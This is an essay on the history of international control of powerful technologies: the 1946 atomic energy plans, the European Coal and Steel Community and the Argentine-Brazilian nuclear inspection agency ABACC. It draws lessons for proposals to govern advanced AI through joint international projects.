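In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government proposed to hand the dangerous parts of atomic energy, eventually including the bombs, to an international authority. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. They call it a rare moment when influential people seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly.

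In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy on the grounds that the bomb was uniquely destructive, there was no adequate defence against it, and no country could keep it to itself. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare an American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which gave the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives.

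### From inspection to ownership

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) rejects the obvious plan of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to enforce the ban, for several reasons. Making fuel for power stations is much the same work as making material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. Guarding a single uranium separation plant might take 300 inspectors, who would have to monitor scientists as well as check meters. Few able engineers would want the job, and Americans would resent the prying as much as anyone. Countries that suspected others of cheating would also have a reason to cheat themselves.

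The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run all dangerous operations. They called an operation dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. The Authority would run the uranium mines, the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and would do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical research and some power generation.

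The Authority's monopoly made inspection much easier. Under a simple ban on weapons, a uranium mine would be legal, and inspectors would have to find out where its ore went. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be illegal whatever its owner intended, and the consultants called the discovery of one a "danger signal". Every known route to a bomb needed uranium, so controlling uranium would cover them all. The Authority's own research would help it recognise new methods, since inspectors could not look for a factory that used a method they had never heard of.

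A government could still seize the plants on its territory, and the Authority would have at most a token guard to stop it. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that the other countries would have similar facilities if one seized its own. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the document became known, estimates that a country would need "a year or more" after a seizure to produce enough weapons to influence a war. The other countries could use that warning time to arm themselves or to act together.

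The plan's main technical weakness was its reliance on "denaturing", which meant mixing the fuel for licensed power reactors with another isotope (a variant of the same element) that was supposed to make it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that a skilled country could undo this, and thought it would take two or three years to make a few weapons from one reactor's fuel. The idea drew questions as soon as the report came out, and on 9 April the Department of State (1946) announced that General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had called scientists together to assess it. Zaidi and Dafoe regard denaturing as a gamble on a speculative fix that later experience has not supported.

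### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan. He opened his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), by describing a choice "between the quick and the dead". Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal five days later.

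| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard | The Authority owns mines and dangerous plants | The Authority controls dangerous plants, while private industry mines and refines | States promise not to make or use atomic weapons |
| First step | The Authority takes control of raw materials | The Soviet Union submits to a survey of its resources | States destroy their atomic weapons |
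| When the United States gives up its bombs | Late, on a date to be negotiated | Late | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Response to cheating | Other states use the warning time to respond | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country's own courts punish offenders, and the Security Council veto remains |

Baruch's most prominent change concerned punishment, which he wanted to be "immediate, swift, and sure", possibly including atomic attack. He wanted no permanent member of the Security Council to be able to veto it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's account contrasts this with the original report, which relied more on transparency and cooperative security than on immediate punishment.

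Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was irrelevant. So did Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, who observed that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they chose, even by going to war. The Soviet Union had more reason to care, because the United States and its allies dominated the Security Council and could have used it to authorise action against Moscow. Baruch was therefore demanding a concession that would leave the Soviet Union more exposed and give the United States little extra protection. He had also told the American public that this concession was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

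On 30 December 1946 the UN commission voted ten to none to adopt a report based on Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Peter Kihss (1946), who covered the vote for the *New York Herald Tribune*, wrote that Gromyko again objected that ending the veto would violate the UN Charter. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, so the abstentions amounted to a rejection.

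The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and five years later the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took up partial measures (Signore Galilei, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, 2026).

### Who moves first

Suppose state A has bombs, while state B has none but keeps the locations of its mines and laboratories secret. Under a deal between them, B would open its territory to a survey and A would give up its bombs. If B moves first, A has both the bombs and a list of targets until it disarms. If A moves first, it has no bombs and cannot tell whether B is building some until B allows the survey. In either case, nothing compels the second state to carry out its part.

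Suppose each state values the completed deal at 4, the present situation at 2 and being left exposed at −4. It then makes sense for a state to move first only if it is at least 75% confident that the other will follow. If both are 60% confident, neither will move first, even though both want the deal.

Smaller steps can help by lowering the threshold. If the first step exposes a state to only a quarter of the loss, the state is left with 0.5 when its partner fails to reciprocate, and the threshold falls to about 43%. This assumes that a partner who reciprocates the first step will complete the rest. It also assumes that the process can be divided into small steps, which may not be possible because a state that reveals where its mines are cannot undo the disclosure, even if it can rebuild bombs it has dismantled.

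In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and required no matching step from the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then stopped, having given up little. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and was being asked to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan reversed the risk, since the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before inspectors could establish whether the Soviet Union was making any.

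The consultants had left the timetable to the negotiators. They thought it would affect whether countries accepted the plan, but not whether the plan would work once in operation. They also assured American readers that the United States would be in a "favorable position" if the arrangement broke down during the transition. This was meant to calm fears in Washington, but the same American advantage was what Moscow had to worry about.

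A State Department plan of December 1945 had a more flexible timetable, which would have let one stage begin before the previous one was complete. This could have shortened the time either side was exposed. But when Byrnes presented the American proposal in Moscow that month, he left out key passages on stages. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning there were more than enough causes to produce it. The causes are worth separating because they have different implications for later agreements.

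Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would weaken the regime and help an enemy plan an attack. The second fear was reasonable. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force before the Soviet Union got the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed presenting the Baruch Plan as an ultimatum, with atomic strikes on Soviet nuclear facilities if Moscow refused. American planners did not know where to aim, which was one of the main obstacles to such an attack, and a survey of Soviet resources would have helped them. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

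Stalin's own bomb programme may have been enough to doom the plan. He committed fully to the programme after Hiroshima, and he seems not to have feared an arms race, since he expected to catch up or to compensate with conventional forces. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, but added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. This account is consistent with Stalin wanting the bomb whatever the Americans did, but also with his being open to holding back if he had believed they would. He probably wanted it regardless, though this is uncertain because historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

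Many American officials thought they could wait. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. He was confident partly because of a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which outsiders could not question because they did not know about it. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. The American monopoly was also weaker than planners assumed. One war plan of January 1946 relied on 196 bombs when the country had about seven, and Truman had no clear idea of the number. After demobilisation, the American army in Europe was much smaller than the Soviet one, and officials were reluctant to give up the weapon they thought made up the difference.

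On both sides, sincerity varied by person and over the course of 1946. The consultants believed in their plan. Truman was interested early in the year but lost interest by the middle of it, as he came to see Soviet foreign policy as aggressive. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of documents on the Soviet response, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. By the second half of 1946, both governments valued the talks largely as propaganda. This looks more like a result of the other obstacles than a separate cause of the talks' failure, because a government that expects a deal to fail has reason to prepare to blame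 the other side.

American politics also made an agreement less likely. News of Soviet atomic spying in February 1946 reduced public support for sharing control. Scientists were the strongest lobby for an agreement, but they spent much of that year fighting over who would control atomic energy at home. Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. They think success would have required much larger changes, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity between the two countries. Parity would have eased the sequencing problem, because two states with similar forces can take matching steps at the same time, as later nuclear treaties required.

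### The limits of the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers find that history useful for concepts such as deterrence and for warnings about what fails. They also value the 1946 precedent because it shows that governments can take very ambitious proposals seriously, and some have revived the idea of international control. Most are wary of copying nuclear institutions, and many criticise proposals for an "IAEA for AI". The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules even for physical material, and software is harder to monitor and changes faster.

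Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences, including the leading role of private companies in AI. Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do, but governments may have to act on AI before any similar demonstration of its worst harms. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate after an attack. AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful, so it may be harder to persuade a government that it has enough.

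Control of a scarce physical input is the part of the 1946 plan that transfers best to AI. Several of the works Hatz reviews treat advanced chips as the consultants treated uranium, because few companies can make them. A rule against unlicensed clusters of chips would work like the rule against unlicensed mines, since inspectors would not have to establish the owner's intent. Hatz also reports two limits to the comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can use them without repeating the training.

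The 1946 plan would have given other countries more warning of a seizure than a similar plan for AI might. A government that seized an atomic plant would still have had to make the material and build the bombs. One that seized an international AI data centre might have a working system at once, and could copy it elsewhere before anyone responded. Spreading data centres among countries would still prevent one host from taking all the compute, but it would not by itself give the others a year to react. Plans for joint AI development therefore need some other way to delay a government that breaks the agreement.

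Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the groups Hatz reviews, think Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue from this that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. If China is only months behind the United States in AI, the gap is much smaller than it was in 1946. That should make matching steps easier to design, even though AI capability is hard to measure.

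## The European Coal and Steel Community and plans for joint AI projects

In May 1950, less than four years after the vote on the Baruch Plan, France proposed putting the French and West German coal and steel industries under a common authority. Armies needed coal and steel much as bomb-makers needed uranium, and France and Germany had fought three wars in 70 years. West Germany accepted, four neighbours joined them, and the authority was operating by 1952.

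### Controls on the Ruhr

France had first tried to control German industry from outside. The mines and steelworks of the Ruhr valley had armed Hitler's Germany, and after the war France wanted to put them under international ownership. Britain and the United States refused. In April 1949 the three powers and the Benelux countries compromised on an International Authority for the Ruhr. CVCE, a University of Luxembourg archive on European integration, has the founding text, *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949).

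The Ruhr Authority decided how much of the region's coal, coke and steel Germans had to export. It could order changes to German prices and transport rates and send investigators into German firms, but it had no such powers over French or Belgian ones. Germany had three of the 15 votes, and the occupying powers would cast them until they judged that a German government had taken on its obligations.

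Many Germans saw the Authority as a thinly disguised arm of the occupation, according to CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr*. Konrad Adenauer, who became chancellor in September 1949, wanted to extend it to the French, Belgian and Luxembourg coalfields. France was also dissatisfied, because the Americans and British dominated the Authority, but did not want to free German industry from international supervision altogether.

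### What France and Germany gained

Jean Monnet, the head of France's planning commission, drafted a plan with a small group and kept it from almost everyone else, including the steel companies. Foreign Minister Robert Schuman announced it on 9 May 1950. According to the text in the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, the plan would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

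Monnet made a less lofty case to the French cabinet, and Acheson (1950) relayed a summary of it in *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan*. German producers wanted to raise their steel capacity to 14 million tons, and Monnet expected France to resist and then give way to American pressure. He predicted that Germany would then dump cheap steel, France would protect its own mills, the pre-war cartels would return, and Germany might turn to the Soviet bloc for markets. France was therefore offering to share control it expected to lose anyway. In return, its steelmakers would get coal on the same terms as their German competitors. Monnet's staff thought Lorraine's steel industry would benefit, though perhaps a fifth of French coal capacity would have to close.

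West Germany gained equal standing. Schuman promised Adenauer that the Ruhr Authority would disappear once the common market in coal and steel existed. In May 1951 the British Foreign Office (1951) recommended giving up both the Authority and the Allied limits on German steel production soon after the new treaty took effect. The German Social Democrats still voted against the treaty, but Adenauer could point to gains from cooperating. Italy and the Benelux countries gained the same access to supplies and a vote on how the system worked.

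France and Germany also gained early warning of rearmament. Spartacus Educational's *Schuman Plan* reprints a passage in which Adenauer recalled Schuman's argument that rearmament always showed first in rising output of coal, iron and steel. A common authority would let each country see the first signs in the other.

### What the High Authority could do

CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) sets out the Community's rules in 100 articles. A High Authority of nine members ran the Community by majority vote. Members served six-year terms and could not take instructions from any government, and no more than two could come from the same country. The High Authority's powers varied considerably by subject.

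| Subject | What the High Authority could do itself | Where governments had a say |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand data from firms, send officials to check it and fine firms that lied | Member states had to give those officials the powers of their own tax inspectors |
| Investment | Lend to firms, demand their plans in advance, and bar outside finance for projects that relied on forbidden subsidies | Ministers had to agree unanimously before it could finance certain other works |
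| Prices | Ban discrimination by nationality, require public price lists, and set maximum prices or, in a crisis, minimum ones | It had to consult ministers but did not need their consent |
| Production | Publish forecasts, which did not bind firms | It needed ministers' agreement to impose quotas in a slump. In a shortage, it could allocate supplies if ministers failed to agree |

The Community also had its own income, from a levy of up to 1% on the value of coal and steel production. A European Parliament study counts this independent power to raise money among the treaty's original features.

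Several bodies limited the High Authority's power. A Council of ministers voted on the most sensitive decisions, and an ordinary majority had to include a country that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel, which in practice meant France or West Germany. An Assembly of 78 delegates from the national parliaments could force the High Authority's nine members to resign by a two-thirds vote. Governments and companies could challenge decisions before a Court of seven judges, though the Court could not normally review the High Authority's economic judgement.

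Penalties for governments were mild. If a state ignored its obligations, the High Authority could, with the support of two-thirds of the Council, withhold payments or let the other members discriminate against that state's coal and steel. The treaty did not change who owned the mines and mills. A government set on war could still have seized the plants on its territory, so the Schuman Declaration exaggerated when it said war would become "materially impossible". But preparing for war in secret would have been harder, because foreign officials were entitled to check the steel companies' books.

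The 1946 plan for atomic energy would have gone much further than the Community did, by having an international body own the dangerous plants. The Community needed less control because a few more tons of steel would not decide a war, and because Allied troops were already in Germany. Its governments also held it back when they disagreed. In May 1959, as CVCE records, the Council refused to let the High Authority declare a crisis in the coal industry. The treaty expired in July 2002 after its full 50-year term.

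### From institution to expectation

By then hardly anyone in France or Germany thought war between the two countries was possible. Karl Deutsch and his colleagues had described this condition in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957). They defined a security community as a group of people who believe that they can and must solve their common problems through "peaceful change", normally through institutions and without large-scale force. Members may merge under one government, as the thirteen American colonies did. More often they stay independent, like the United States and Canada. Deutsch thought independent states could form such a community if their main political values were compatible and their governments could respond to each other's needs quickly and without violence.

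Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett tried to explain how this happens in *Security Communities* (1998). In their account, states first begin to coordinate because of something like a common threat or a change in their economies. They trade more and set up organisations, and their officials learn what to expect from each other. Trust and some sense of belonging together may follow. Adler and Barnett call a community nascent when its members meet only the basic expectation of peaceful change, and mature when they have also built joint institutions or a common defence.

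This fits Western Europe quite well. Foreign ministers and occupying armies had handled disputes over the Ruhr. After 1952, French and German officials argued about freight rates and price lists in the same building, and the loser could go to court. If Hopf is right about habit, that dull routine may have done more for peace than the declaration's promise to end war.

### Other explanations for the peace

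The Community may also have been a result of peace more than a cause of it. American protection is the strongest rival explanation for that peace. NATO was a year old when Schuman announced the plan, and its members' troops in Germany limited what France could lose by trusting its neighbour. In the trust formula, this lowers *L*, the loss from being the only side to show restraint. Washington also backed the plan. In a telegram of 10 May, Acheson (1950) worried that it might create a cartel or give France control of the Ruhr. But a week later, the US State Department asked Truman to praise it in public (*Memorandum for the President*, 1950).

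Yet the same protection existed in 1949, and it did not make the Ruhr Authority acceptable to Germans. Greece and Turkey both joined NATO in 1952 and still came close to war over Cyprus in 1974. An outside guarantee seems to make the risks of cooperation bearable, but not to end former enemies' fear of each other.

The Soviet threat explains much of the urgency. Monnet's memorandum described officials who could think of little except the Cold War. In 1990 the realist John Mearsheimer warned that Western Europe's powers might begin arming against each other, but France and Germany did not do so after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. This is decent evidence that the expectation of peace had outlasted the Soviet threat, which was one of its causes. It is weaker evidence that the Community produced that expectation, since the American troops who stayed in Germany could also have done so.

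Germany's defeat and division explain why Adenauer accepted the Schuman Plan so quickly. His country had no army, foreign troops occupied it, and almost any arrangement that treated it as an equal was an improvement. But defeat had not been enough to secure a lasting peace after the First World War. France occupied the Ruhr in 1923 to enforce reparations, which left Germans bitter. The peace after the Second World War lasted even after West Germany rearmed and reunited with the East.

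France and Germany were also democracies in 1923, so democracy alone cannot explain the change. Many scholars count Southeast Asia as a security community despite its authoritarian governments, and Andrej Tusicisny concluded in 2007 that earlier writers had overestimated the importance of liberal values. Democracy may still have helped the treaty last, because companies and members of parliament had their own ways to defend it.

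American protection and German weakness probably made the Community safe to try, and equal rules gave Germans a reason to support it. Its own effect is hard to measure because the same six countries set up a much wider common market in 1958 and had many other dealings with each other.

The failure of the European Defence Community shows how little trust there was at first. In May 1952 the six governments signed a treaty to combine their forces, including new German units, in a European army. France had proposed the idea so that West Germany could rearm, as the United States wanted, without having its own army. In August 1954 the French National Assembly shelved the treaty by 319 votes to 264. Some deputies feared German soldiers even in a European army, and others would not give up a French army. West Germany joined NATO the next year instead, after Britain promised to keep troops on the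 Continent and Adenauer promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on German soil.

France was willing to share control of its steel industry but not of its army, and it relied on its allies to deal with the military risk. Plans for joint AI projects face the same divide, because governments may see advanced AI either as an industry or as the core of their future armed forces.

### Three designs for a joint AI project

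The most familiar proposal is a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European governments founded near Geneva in 1954. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) finds five different ideas behind the phrase and no agreement on what such a body would be for. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to repeat CERN's success when she announced new AI data centres in February 2025. But Switzerland, which hosts CERN, might not qualify to take part. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, a Commission spokeswoman said the initiative was normally for EU countries.

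A more concrete version appeared on 2 December 2026, when France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Finland and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that a consortium of states will own a non-profit laboratory, and that private partners have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The governments are considering adding 100 million hours of processor time a year, equal to about 11,400 processors running day and night, which is far fewer than the leading companies use. The laboratory may produce good science, but it does little for security beyond giving officials practice in working together, because it doesn't restrain anyone.

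The other extreme is a single developer for the whole world. The 2023 TIME essay *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* calls this body the Multilateral AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium, or MAGIC. It would take over the most advanced and risky work from private developers, and it would be illegal for anyone else to attempt such work. Like the 1946 plan for uranium, this would make inspection simpler but require the leading country to hand over its lead.

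The third model is Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces its history. In 1964 the United States could have built the system alone but chose to share it with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise monopolise satellites and ignore poor countries. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and, under the original rules, could not fall below 50.5%. But important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members, so some Europeans had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the votes needed from other members dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could only delay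 these decisions. In 1973 new agreements capped the American share at 40%.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, drew on this history for a tentative design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

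| | CERN for AI (the European initiative) | Single world developer (MAGIC) | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the compute and models | States and companies supply the compute, and the consortium owns the laboratory. Terms for releasing models are unsettled | An international organisation | The project owns the models. Half the compute is in the United States and half in other founding countries |
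| Who has the votes | The consortium's members have yet to settle this | Governments would have to negotiate this | The United States has 52%, and major decisions need two-thirds |
| How it treats outsiders | Other states can join the consortium | Nobody outside may do the riskiest work | Countries that stop frontier training get a share of profits and access to AI products. Others lose AI-related trade |
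| What prevents a secret national project | Nothing, since national projects are legal | A legal ban, which governments would have to enforce | Large training runs need approval, and countries that break the rules lose access to AI trade |

### Whether the United States would be bound

The voting rules in the Intelsat design may constrain the United States less than they seem to. Investors could buy up to 23% of the shares, but companies among them would have no vote. If companies bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the American 52% would become 52 out of 77, or about 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority without any allies. Allies would then depend on a second condition, the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which is in the proposal's summary but not in its draft treaty. If countries bought all 23% instead, the nine founders would have 67% between them, barely enough to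 pass major decisions on their own.

Forethought also proposes physical safeguards. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Six of the nine countries would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Forethought proposes this only if it is technically feasible. Even then, chips have to decrypt a model to run it, so a host government might seize a working system, and its allies would have to notice the seizure before the host disabled their switches.

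American motives are the larger uncertainty. France pooled its steel because it expected to lose control of German steel, whereas the United States leads in AI. Intelsat shows that a leader will sometimes share power over a commercial technology in return for goodwill, but armed forces built their own separate satellite systems. Forethought points out that allies have more to bargain with this time, including the Dutch machines that chipmakers need. They also have new reasons to bargain, since in 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, which cut off its allies too. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes the case this makes for allies to build their own frontier AI, which they could threaten to do to win a real share of control.

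China would be welcome to join the Intelsat project, but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. The founders would also limit their own projects outside the joint one, whereas the victors accepted no such limits on themselves in the Ruhr. But China would still be joining under rules written by others, who would also control the votes. Beijing might well see the project as an enlarged Ruhr Authority, and it has far more power to refuse to join than Germany had in 1949.

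### Concentrated power and faster development

Anyone who took control of a project with a monopoly on the most capable AI would gain great power. Forethought accepts that such a project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would, and worries that it might make decisions slowly and incompetently. But it argues that a project run by the United States alone would be worse, because several democracies would each fear domination by the others and demand checks, and few democratic leaders want to become dictators. This argument is persuasive if the alternative is a national project, but less so if competing companies under decent regulation remain an option. The coal and steel treaty suggests further protections, such as an assembly that can dismiss the managers and a court that hears complaints from companies as well as states.

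The other main objection is that pooling money and chips would bring dangerous systems sooner. The Intelsat plan would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought concedes that this would speed up development but considers the trade-off worthwhile, because a project far ahead of its competitors could stop for months at a crucial point. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument for a lead, but under the Intelsat plan more countries would decide how to use it.

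The bargain is good only if the project does stop. Forethought's draft lists releasing a model as a major decision, but not slowing down training. A safety policy that needs two-thirds support could commit the project in advance to pausing. Without such a rule, the United States could use its ordinary majority to keep going, and any country outside the project would have a reason to speed up.

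## Argentina and Brazil open their nuclear programmes to each other

Argentina and Brazil began to cooperate on nuclear technology in the late 1970s, when generals ruled both countries and each had plans for a war against the other. Unlike France and West Germany, which pooled their coal and steel with American troops close at hand, they had no outside protection from each other. Both belonged to a loose defence pact for the Americas, but it kept no forces between them. Both governments had refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and admit international inspectors. They were also working, partly in secret, on enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Today each country's experts inspect the other's nuclear plants.

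### From the river dams to the test shaft

The two governments first had to settle a dispute over the Paraná River. Brazil was building the huge Itaipu Dam there, a few miles from the Argentine border, and Argentina feared the dam would interfere with its own plans downstream. The two countries and Paraguay reached a settlement in 1979. In May 1980 Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement to cooperate on nuclear energy, during the first visit by a Brazilian president to Argentina in more than four decades.

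The idea of mutual inspection had come from an American three years earlier. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) presents the transcript of a meeting at which retired officials from both countries went through declassified documents with historians. The discoveries included a visit to both capitals in August 1977 by Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, who suggested that the two countries inspect each other outside the NPT. Brazil's foreign ministry immediately dismissed the plan, but the Argentines liked it and kept proposing versions of it for years.

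Meanwhile the two governments began giving each other advance notice of nuclear developments. Argentina told Brazil about its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, before announcing it to the world in 1983. By November 1985 civilians governed both countries, and Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil signed the first of several joint declarations on nuclear policy at Foz do Iguaçu. In 1987 Sarney wrote to Alfonsín to give him similar notice of Brazil's own success with enrichment.

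In July 1987 President Alfonsín of Argentina showed President Sarney of Brazil around the Pilcaniyeu uranium enrichment plant, which Argentina had never opened to the public. In April 1988 Sarney hosted him at a secret plant at Iperó, in São Paulo state, where they agreed to set up a permanent commission on nuclear cooperation. These visits could not show whether engineers were hiding uranium. However, Spektor (2015) points out in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* that the visits and declarations helped the presidents assert control over their nuclear programmes, despite objections from some military officers.

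The relationship came under most strain over a Brazilian air force site at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, where the military had dug shafts suitable for a nuclear explosion. The site became public in late 1986, and the Brazilian government denied its purpose until 1990. Argentina already knew about the site and kept talking to Brazil. In September 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed the test shaft.

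On 18 July 1991 the two countries signed an agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. They also gave up "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which supporters had wanted for work such as digging canals but which require what is in effect a bomb. The agreement created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). That December the two governments and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA that accepted full inspection, and it took effect in March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT, which also requires full inspection, in 1995, and Brazil joined in 1998.

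### How ABACC works

ABACC is based in Rio de Janeiro. A commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians sets its policy. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), its secretariat has 12 members, six from each country, and 11 support staff. The secretary and deputy secretary swap jobs every year. In most technical departments, ABACC pairs an Argentine official with a Brazilian one.

Each government nominates inspectors from among people who work in its own nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions in the other country rather than employing them permanently.

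| ABACC's work in 2024 | In Argentina | In Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities under inspection | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| Unannounced inspections among these | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Working days inspectors spent on inspections | 156 | 387 | 543 |

Brazil took up more of the inspectors' time in 2024, largely because its Angra 2 power station was moving spent fuel into storage, which required inspectors to be there almost continuously for months. ABACC had 100 inspectors that year. It reports 98 inspectors and 119 inspections for 2025.

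*30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) describes how an inspection works. The inspectors first come to Rio, where staff brief them on unresolved issues from earlier visits and give them measuring equipment, numbered seals and copies of the plant's accounts. At the plant, the operator accompanies them while they compare the plant's records with what it has reported, count and weigh material, take samples, and check the seals and camera recordings. Back in Rio, they write a report that includes their judgement of whether the checks were good enough, and the secretariat then evaluates the results again.

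ABACC follows up every discrepancy, and does so faster if dangerous material is involved. If nobody can explain the discrepancy, the secretariat reports an anomaly to the commission, which informs the country concerned. If either country has broken the agreement, the commission must tell both governments. The offender must then correct the breach, but ABACC cannot force it to. The other country can suspend or leave the agreement, and would presumably then reconsider its own restraint.

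The IAEA takes part in most inspections and shares cameras and other equipment with ABACC, but must reach its own conclusions. This matters because two neighbours could collude or be reluctant to accuse each other. An Argentine engineer who finds a problem in Brazil knows that Brazilians will soon be inspecting plants in Argentina. That could make the engineer more careful or more lenient, and foreign governments cannot tell which.

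ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections by April 2025, according to its secretary, Marzo (2025). On an average day, three or four inspectors are on a mission. Hopf's theory of habit supports this kind of joint routine. ABACC found no evidence of a violation in 2024, so its procedures for ordinary work have been tested far more than its procedures for a crisis.

### Why two military governments began to cooperate

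Civilian rule, the most familiar explanation for the opening, seems to have helped the two countries go much further in a direction they had already taken. Military governments settled the dispute over the dams and signed the 1980 agreement, and Argentina's generals were still in office when the country told Brazil about Pilcaniyeu. Civilians did most of what followed, including the visits to secret plants and the agreement on inspections. Alfonsín wanted international commitments partly to help him control his own armed forces. Yet Brazil was still denying the truth about Cachimbo under Sarney, who was also a civilian.

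American pressure was a large part of why the generals cooperated. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter persuaded West Germany to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from Brazil, while Argentina was arguing with the United States over a reactor and a heavy-water plant. A 1978 law then cut off American nuclear supplies to countries that did not open all their plants to inspectors. Argentina and Brazil both thought the rules protected the countries that already had the bomb. They responded by doing more of the work themselves and hiding some of it. But they also thought foreigners would have less reason to interfere if the two countries showed, by cooperating, that they weren't racing each other.

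American pressure created some of the secrecy that mutual inspection later had to overcome. The pressure became more useful once American officials saw that hard bargaining was failing and began to accept mutual inspection as enough, even if Argentina and Brazil stayed outside the NPT. The two countries could then relieve the pressure without appearing to surrender.

Existing ties between the two countries' diplomats and scientists made this easier. The two foreign ministries had worked together at the United Nations since the 1950s. Many of the nuclear scientists had trained together in Europe or the United States, and they kept meeting at conferences while their governments were quarrelling. Spektor reports anecdotal evidence that the scientists shared a good deal of information informally, and that neither group seriously expected the other country to build a bomb.

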